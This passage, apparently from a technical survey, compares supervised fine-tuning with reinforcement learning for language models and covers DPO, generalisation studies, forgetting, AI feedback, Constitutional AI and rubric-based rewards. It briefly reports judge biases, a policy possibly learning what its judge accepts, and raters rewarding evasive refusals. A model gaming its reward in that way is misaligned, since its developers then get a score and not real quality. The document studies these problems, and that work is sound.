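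The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with unlimited data, because enough preference pairs would determine the best policy directly. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the amount of preference data changed. Swamy and colleagues think the available data was far too small for the gap to close. They may be right, but then the test neither supports nor refutes the prediction.

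### Other reasons for a policy to be a poor judge

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a model can learn to judge answers through its log-probabilities without learning to write good ones. A DPO-style reward depends only on how much an answer's probability has changed from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts. Training could make correct answers up to ten times as likely and wrong ones slightly less likely. The model would then rank every correct answer above every wrong one but still write a correct answer only about once in 100 million attempts.

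They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a cycle is easy, but there is no known efficient way to find one in general. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned from pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its log-probabilities ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the Pythia model couldn't write a single correct cycle.

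Razin and colleagues argue that policies usually score answers less accurately than reward models because policies depend on exact words. Raising a policy's score for one answer may not raise its score for a paraphrase, and may even lower it. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is often similar for answers with similar meanings. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the policies were less accurate than reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but as accurate or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

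So a policy's lower score on held-out preferences doesn't prove that it failed because writing is harder than judging. But the experiment doesn't contradict the broader point about RL. The model that learned to judge Hamiltonian cycles still couldn't write one, so fitting preferences well isn't enough to produce good answers.

### When the reward model makes things worse

The equivalence theorems assume that reward models and policies can represent the same things. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when they can't. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the results are:

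| | The policy network can represent the best policy | It can't |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model can represent the true reward | RLHF and DPO are equally good | RLHF is at least as good |
| It can't | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

In the top right, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO fits a policy to all the preferences even though the policy can't match them, and may end up with a worse one. In the bottom left, the reward model loses information that DPO would have kept, so fitting a separate reward model makes the result worse.

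Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO when reward models and policies have the same limits. However, their online DPO uses true preferences for its new samples, while the version in Swamy and colleagues' experiment uses only the reward model's predictions.

Limited data can favour RLHF even if both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues study a simple two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of an answer's $d$ features. They show that with $n$ preference pairs, a reward model's error can shrink like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. The reason, which is close to Swamy and colleagues' explanation, is that a policy has to learn the value of possible continuations, and this can depend on many features even if the reward depends on few. If $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, a share similar to those measured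 in one real reward model, the reward model's bound is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. The reward model's guarantee requires a slow fitting method, and the guarantee for a faster method is weaker.

They found a similar pattern with a small GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. An ordinary reward model beat the one implied by DPO as the amount of data fell. This supports an advantage in data use better than the steady gap in the summarisation experiment does, although it measures how well the models judge text, not how well they write it.

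### Rewards that bring new information

Some rewards add no new information but still help the model search for useful outputs that aren't in the data. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts with questions and reference answers, as SFT would. The data contain no reasoning to copy, so the model has to find useful reasoning by trial and error. It writes some reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to the reference answer. If one line of reasoning makes the right answer 50% likely and another makes it 5% likely, the rewards are −0.7 and −3.0, and training favours the first.

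This worked about as well as a right-or-wrong reward, or better, on questions with checkable answers, but it only matched SFT on questions with long answers and no mechanical check. Searching can therefore get more out of the same data, but it doesn't always.

The data-processing argument doesn't apply when the score comes from outside the training data. Running a unit test on a new program can reveal a fault that none of the demonstrations covered. A test that 25% of programs pass gives only 0.81 bits of information per attempt, and one that 1% pass gives only 0.08 bits, but the developer can run it on as many new programs as they like. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that using this right-or-wrong feedback can be far better than copying successful reasoning.

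New human labels have the same advantage. If a reward model has wrongly learned to favour long summaries, a rater can correct it by comparing some of them with shorter ones. But the rater can judge only what the policy writes, and Zhao and colleagues note that training on preferences between a model's own answers mostly reshapes its existing behaviour.

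## What do direct comparisons of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning find?

OpenAI published one of the first large comparisons in 2022, with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to compare answers from GPT-3, a supervised model and a model that had also gone through RLHF. The raters liked the RLHF model's answers best and GPT-3's least. They preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the RLHF model differed from the supervised model in both its training method and the amount of human data it used, so the result doesn't show how well a supervised model would have done with more demonstrations.

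Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thought there was a real but modest difference between the company's early models text-davinci-002, tuned with supervised training, and text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF. He also thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good written dialogues. Average scores may understate the difference, though, because they don't measure how a chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it.

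### Following rules that change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that can read text and images. After a first round of SFT, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

In one task, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north", and the test requires relative ones such as "left". The prompt always states the current rule. Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, by switching from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

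| What changed in the test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, streets described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

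RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But with new card values, RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points, and most of the gap between the two methods came from SFT's decline. The RL setup also let the model revise its answer after comments from an automatic checker, and RL's advantage in the card game depended heavily on these extra attempts. For the same computation, RL raised the score on new card values by 6 points with up to ten checks per game, but by only 0.5 points with one check.

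The 1.3% for directions is lower than the score expected from random moves. A model that still answers "north" when the prompt requires "left" would score this low even if it had picked the correct direction.

### Did the model forget the task or ignore the prompt?

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt gave them new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. The SFT models' success usually rose briefly and then fell to almost zero, as in Chu and colleagues' experiments.

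Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words. The Sokoban models did about as well on this version as on the original task. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instruction, because it had never varied during training and they had not needed to use it.

The researchers addressed this by varying the prompt. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words, told the model which move each one stood for, and wrote the demonstration in those words. SFT models trained this way did much better with move names they had never seen, and they succeeded far less often in the fake version.

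Training on varied prompts didn't prepare the model for harder puzzles, such as larger grids with two boxes. For these, Lin and colleagues added demonstrations with written-out reasoning. With both varied prompts and these demonstrations, SFT matched or beat their RL models.

SFT can therefore learn to follow new rules, but this result has two limitations. Someone had to guess in advance that the names of the moves might change, whereas Chu and colleagues' RL model coped with a new rule after training on only one rule. The reasoning in the demonstrations also came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with RL. SFT could pass this reasoning on, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have obtained it as easily without RL.

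### When to stop the supervised training

The result also depends on when SFT stops. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes models whose scores on new situations peaked early, for example a fifth of the way through SFT, and then fell while scores on the training task kept rising. RL after SFT recovered much of the loss. Someone who compared only the final SFT model with the RL model would therefore mistake this recovery for a new ability to generalise.

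In similar experiments, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL generally did no better on new situations than the best earlier SFT checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). This is a strong objection to Chu and colleagues' slogan. But developers can find the best checkpoint only by testing on new situations, and they may not know which ones the model will face. RL would therefore be useful if it made the choice of when to stop SFT less important, even if it added no new ability.

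### From maths to other subjects

Renaming a move changes a task in only a narrow way. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve tasks in areas such as science, planning and reading. RL raised the average on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem improved maths about as much as RL but did worse than RL on the other tasks, especially when the solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, rather than from the RL-trained model itself.

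Hou and colleagues point out that this comparison gives RL more data. For each problem, RL trains on eight answers and SFT on one. They therefore gave SFT as many answers as RL had used:

| SFT data | Number of answers | Result on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer per problem | About 15,000 | Worse than RL |
| As many right answers as in RL | About 39,000 | Slightly worse than RL |
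| As many right and wrong answers as in RL | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |
| The same number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Better than RL |

About 71% of the answers in the largest datasets were wrong, and SFT trained the model to copy them. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain many correct steps. They also labelled the solution methods in the data and found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods, which the model then used more often in other subjects.

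The best data came mostly from the RL-trained model, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A developer using this method would therefore have to run RL first and then generate 138,000 answers.

The scores on MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tasks, also look odd. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. A score that far below chance probably means that the scorer couldn't find an answer in the expected format. If so, some of RL's advantage comes from better formatting. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

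RL can clearly outperform SFT even on the subject it trains on, if the demonstrations don't suit the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on the MATH problems. RL improved their scores. SFT on a 7B model's solutions didn't, and SFT on human solutions cut the smallest model's score from 22.6% to 8.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that people leave out steps that a small model needs. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that SFT does well only when the student can copy the teacher exactly.

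*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing SFT runs with one another. It finds that transfer to new subjects depends on the optimisation, the data and the model's ability, so the loss function alone is not enough to predict it.

### Forgetting old skills

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Models forget more when trained harder, whatever the method, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and RL models that had reached the same score on the new task. The RL models kept nearly all their old skills, while the SFT models lost more as they got better at the new task.

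Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the tuned one, measured only on prompts from the new task. They tested this most thoroughly on a small image network that had to identify handwritten digits as odd or even, and could answer with any digit of the right kind. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both SFT and RL. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

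An example shows why RL might drift less. Suppose the starting model gives four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are right. There are many ways to be right every time:

| Tuned model | First answer | Second answer | KL from tuned to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original proportions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Always gives the first answer | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
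| Always gives the second answer | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

If we sample from the starting model and throw away the wrong answers, we get the proportions in the top row. No other perfect policy is closer to the starting model. To see this, let $p$ be the starting model, $P$ its chance of being right and $q^*$ the policy in the top row, so that $q^* = p/P$ for right answers. For any policy $q$ that is always right,

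$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln\frac{1}{P} + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*),$$

which is smallest when $q = q^*$. SFT has no such preference. If the demonstrator always writes the second answer, SFT moves the model to the bottom row, although the model already had a perfectly good answer that it used four times as often.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the closest perfect policy. Real training may not reach it exactly, because ordinary gradient steps favour whichever right answer is already more common. The proof also uses the opposite direction of KL from their best predictor, but on the digit task the proof's direction explained 93% of the variation, almost as much as the best predictor did.

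The best counterargument to the claim that RL forgets less comes from experiments in the paper that makes it. On the digit task, a network trained with SFT on the labels calculated to keep it closest to its starting point forgot less than the RL model. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did as well as RL. So the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm, and RL is useful because it finds suitable answers without anyone having to calculate them. Whether the same relationship holds in much larger models is unknown.

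### Does RL teach anything new?

If RL favours answers that the model already gives, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem in maths, coding and visual reasoning, and measured pass@$k$, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

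For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. RL raises this to 90% for 60 of the problems but lowers it to zero for the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 54%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves an average of 99.4% of the problems at least once, while the RL-trained model solves 60%. RL has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but the model can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model occasionally solved.

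A model given many attempts can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to hard problems, so luck doesn't explain everything. The pattern also appeared in coding, where unit tests are much harder to pass by guessing.

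The main reply is that these RL runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many times it tried, and it improved most on tasks where the starting model was weakest. These results show that RL can help a model solve problems it otherwise wouldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts, but not that most RL runs do so.

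RL may be able to do this by combining skills that the model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes a model that learned two skills through SFT, recalling facts and using facts in the prompt, and was then trained with RL on problems that needed both. When the SFT stage was too short, the model did poorly on new problems after RL. More SFT improved the model's scores before RL only moderately, but the model then gained much more from RL. If each of two steps succeeds 10% of the time, a model that can already chain them will succeed 1% of the time, which is often enough for RL to reinforce. If each step succeeds one time in 10,000, the combination succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and RL will probably never have a success to reinforce.

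The two sides disagree about whether a model produces correct answers often enough to be useful, not whether it could ever produce them. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so even a correct proof of an unsolved theorem is already among its possible outputs.

### Is it RL, or the model's own answers?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested separately who wrote the training text and whether training makes bad answers less likely, using four methods on the chemistry questions:

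| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model's own answers | SFT on its right answers | RL (GRPO) |
| Answers from elsewhere | Ordinary SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in each row behaved alike, but those in the top row forgot less than those in the bottom row at the same score on the new task. This result contradicts Lai and colleagues, who attributed RL's advantage to negative examples, but it comes from a single task and so is not conclusive.

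In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make reasoning models reach the same answers with less text. An answer scores 1 if it is right and no longer than a fixed limit, and 0 otherwise. They removed the KL penalty, the baseline and the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. Without a baseline, answers that score 0 drop out of the policy gradient, leaving the SFT loss on the answers that score 1.

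The tests used two DeepSeek reasoning models and five sets of maths problems, with a limit of 3,500 tokens during training. ThinkPrune is a reinforcement learning method that uses the same kind of score.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| ThinkPrune (RL) | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

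Zhao and colleagues tested whether fresh answers mattered by comparing this on-policy version with one that sampled a large batch of answers, filtered them the same way and trained on them before sampling again. Each batch covered as many questions as 50 steps of the on-policy version. After seven rounds of batch training, the 7B model had shortened its answers only a little and lost a good deal of accuracy. The on-policy version shortened them quickly and kept its accuracy. The model, loss and filter were the same, so the difference comes from how recently the model had written the answers.

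Fresh data may also explain part of RL's lead over STaR in Kumar and colleagues' work on self-correction, since some of STaR's data came from an older version of the model. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how much of the gain comes from fresh data, and their result may not carry over to learning something harder, because their model could already solve the problems and only had to do so more briefly.

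The experiment shows that some of GRPO's additions were unnecessary for this task, but not that SFT beat RL. The simpler method used a program to score the model's own answers, and its average update is the same as in the simplest form of policy gradient with that score. The method was also easy to break. Training could collapse if answers were sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, or if each answer's loss was divided by the answer's length.

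### When the demonstrations are as good as the judge

A comparison can also favour RL because the feedback came from a better source than the demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many researchers at the time ran SFT on answers by GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 judge pairs of the tuned model's answers and trained the model on those judgements. The second stage improved the model, and the researchers credited the feedback.

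Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the demonstrations as well as give the feedback. SFT on these demonstrations alone beat the usual recipe of SFT followed by training on feedback. Adding feedback after the GPT-4 demonstrations gave a much smaller gain, which varied between base models. The earlier gain from feedback had come largely from giving the student access to a better model.

The feedback stage used DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, which usually does worse than online training. The result also requires a model that can write demonstrations as well as it can judge. Feedback may still help when no model can provide better demonstrations, for example because the student is already the best one available.

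### Why RL usually needs a supervised start

Most of these experiments ran SFT before RL. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT in the card game, every RL run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the scorer couldn't extract a result from.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and RL samples 16 answers. The chance that all 16 are wrong, which leaves RL with nothing to learn from, is $0.9999^{16}$, or 99.84%. On average, RL has to generate 10,000 answers, or 625 groups of 16, for each success. A short stage of SFT can change this considerably:

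| Chance of a right answer | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 56.0% |
| 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 14.9% |

Larger groups would find more successes, but the average gradient would still be tiny. Suppose the model computes the probability $p$ of the right answer by applying a softmax to a raw score $z$ for each possible answer. RL raises $p$ itself, whose gradient with respect to the right answer's $z$ is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.0001. SFT on the right answer raises $\ln p$, whose gradient is $1-p$, or 0.9999. One demonstration therefore pushes the model towards the right answer about 10,000 times as hard as the average RL update.

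Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result. Let $V(x)$ be the average reward for prompt $x$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers, $T$ the length of the answer and $\gamma$ a measure of how strongly the network's outputs depend on its parameters. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,T\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}.$$

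The gradient vanishes when all the answers score about the same, even if that score is poor. This happens with both reward models and right-or-wrong checks. If every answer is equally rude, a reward for politeness can't teach the model to be more polite. The researchers expect this problem when developers want to reverse an existing habit or when the task is unlike the pretraining text.

Razin and colleagues studied seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5. In three of them, many prompts had poor average rewards and almost no variation in reward. RL barely improved the rewards on these prompts, and it did worse relative to SFT on the datasets where they were more common. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied answers didn't adequately fix this. A small amount of SFT before RL did help. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts let RL reach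 about 95% of the reward that it reached after SFT on all of them.

A strong base model may not need SFT before RL. Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek ran RL successfully without SFT, and they attribute the difference from their own results to the base model.

Too much SFT can also make later RL fail. Chu and colleagues trained one checkpoint for too long on a single card rule, and RL couldn't fix it because the model kept applying that rule. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), RL on a 30-billion-parameter model eventually collapsed when it started after one pass through the SFT data or after 16, but not after eight. Before RL, the model was more accurate after 16 passes than after eight, so choosing between those two by accuracy would have led to the collapse. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, by contrast, a model that fitted its SFT data very closely still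 benefited from RL. The safe amount of SFT seems to depend on the task.

### What the comparisons held equal

None of these experiments varied only the choice between SFT and RL.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Base model | Amount and kind of human data |
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, computation | Who wrote the text, comments from a checker |
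| Lin and colleagues | Tasks, base models | SFT's reasoning examples came from an RL-trained model |
| Hou and colleagues | Base model, problems, number of answers in the largest datasets | Most of the best SFT data came from an RL-trained model |
| Huang and colleagues | Base models, problems | Who wrote the solutions, computation |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Base model, prompts, score on the new task | Who wrote the answers |
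| Yue and colleagues | Problems, number of attempts | The base models had no further training |
| Zhao and colleagues, fresh and older answers | Model, loss, filter, number of questions | How recently the model had written the answers |
| Sharma and colleagues | Strength of the demonstrator and the judge | Kind of signal, who wrote the answers |

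## Can a language model replace human raters?

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human raters to judge the answers. Researchers call a model's scores and comparisons AI feedback, and they call the model a judge. The judge may be a separate model or a copy of the policy, but it stays fixed while the policy trains. The main attraction is the price. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

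### Comparing with a human answer

Goldberg thought RL was necessary but human scoring too slow, and in 2023 he proposed a way round this. Language models are fairly reliable when everything they need is in the text. A model that can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to tell whether two texts make the same claim. His proposal has four steps:

1. Take a prompt and a person's answer from an SFT dataset.
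2. Have the policy write its own answer without seeing the person's.
3. Have a second model, trained for this purpose, compare the two. It can check whether they mean the same thing, or whether one contains facts that the other lacks.
4. Use the result as the reward.

"The capital is Paris" then scores as well as "Paris". A made-up answer gets a low score, and the policy never has to reproduce a fact it hasn't learned.

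Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used a simpler comparison. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for the policy's answer and the person's, the reward is

$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 examples, with eight answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to open-ended instructions, the trained model won 26.3% of comparisons. SFT on the same data gave 21.0%, and SFT followed by RLSR gave 30.7%.

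With a second dataset, the results were mixed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 25.0 | 56.7 |
| SFT | 48.9 | 20.0 | 65.2 |
| RLSR, small embedding model | 53.8 | 24.3 | 56.7 |
| RLSR, large embedding model | 57.9 | 24.9 | 62.8 |

SFT changed the model more than RLSR did, improving it in programming but making it worse on the other two. RLSR kept the model closer to where it started, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting. Similarity of meaning is also a coarse measure. An embedding model probably gives "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" similar lists of numbers, although one of them may be an overdose. Goldberg's check for differing facts would be more likely to catch the difference.

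### Choosing by written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One is that the model should choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

Training starts with a supervised stage. The researchers give a model trained only to be helpful a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. They ask it to criticise its answer according to a principle, and it responds that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then ask for a revised answer, and it advises against the idea. They repeat the criticism and revision four times with randomly chosen principles, then run SFT on the revised answers.

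The second stage uses RL:

1. The SFT model writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A feedback model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and gives each answer a probability of being the better one.
3. A reward model learns from these probabilities.
4. RL trains the policy with that reward model, as in RLHF.

People still supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, which the researchers mixed with 182,831 AI-generated comparisons on harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels.

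Part of this advantage probably came from a change in instructions. The raters who supplied the older human labels had often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", whereas the crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that explained the objection. The result is therefore better evidence that AI labels are easy to update than that they are more accurate. Rewriting a principle takes minutes, much less time than collecting new human labels.

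### Do AI labels match human ones?

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels directly. They call training on AI labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their judge, a large PaLM 2 model, read a forum post and two summaries, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave probabilities to the tokens "1" and "2". They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, and used each to train a small PaLM 2 policy. People then compared the two policies' summaries.

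| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

In a separate test, people rated 88% of answers as harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% after supervised fine-tuning.

The judge agreed with the human label on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, while people agree with one another on 73% to 77%. This comparison makes the judge look better than it should, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had a confident preference. The judge agreed with human labels less often on dialogue, at about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

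A judge the same size as the policy agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, but the policy trained on its labels still beat SFT 68% of the time. This is probably because a reward model learns from many labels, so random mistakes tend to cancel. If each label is independently right 62.7% of the time, the majority of 25 labels is right about 90% of the time. Consistent mistakes, such as always preferring the longer summary, don't cancel.

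Newer studies often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6. The table compares results from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026).

| Study | What the raters judged | Judge and people | People and people |
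|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether an answer broke a rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What became of a model's claim after a user disagreed | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* | Suggestions for improving a user interface | 0.48 | 0.72 |

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with each of two human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other. It gave the same score out of five as one rater in 80% of cases and as the other in 62%, while the two raters gave the same score in 56%.

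A language model and human raters can have similar averages but make different mistakes. In the study of user disagreement, the judge sorted answers into four categories. When two people had agreed on the category, the judge chose the same one only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the categories into two, keeping the claim or dropping it. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 78% agreement with manual labels on open questions but notable weaknesses on other kinds of prompt.

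### Splitting a judgement into checks

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge decides whether the policy's answer meets each one. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

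$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose someone asks what to do about a small burn, and the policy writes three answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions painkillers | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending butter | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
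| Score | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

The best answer scores highest, and the developer can see why. But B, which recommends putting butter on the burn, scores higher than C, which is brief and gives no bad advice. An answer could also make several false claims without losing points if the rubric doesn't mention them.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. The table shows scores for this version on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

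| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge sees only the prompt and answer | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts.

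Rubrics also help where a mechanical check exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of rubric and verifiable rewards did better than either alone.

### Length, position and the judge's own style

Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two answers influenced judges, especially small ones. They therefore ran the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label becomes 60%. This works only if the judge also responds to the content. If a judge always picks the first answer, every label becomes 50% and doesn't show which answer is better.

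RL with either AI or human labels led to longer answers than SFT. After Lee and colleagues corrected for length, the RL policies still beat SFT on the summarising and helpfulness tasks, but neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement on another dataset. Penalising length during training may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction in DPO-style training didn't stop quality from falling late in training, and may have made the problem worse.

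Judges can also favour text like their own. To limit this, the user-interface study used GPT-5.4 to judge output from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from a different family. GPT-5.4 was too lenient, with a false-positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence that asked it to be more conservative raised its kappa from 0.40 to the 0.48 in the table.

Developers can look inside the network of an open-weight judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes internal directions that carry a judge's position and length biases, which researchers can switch off. The same method could also strengthen the biases.

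### When the score rises and quality falls

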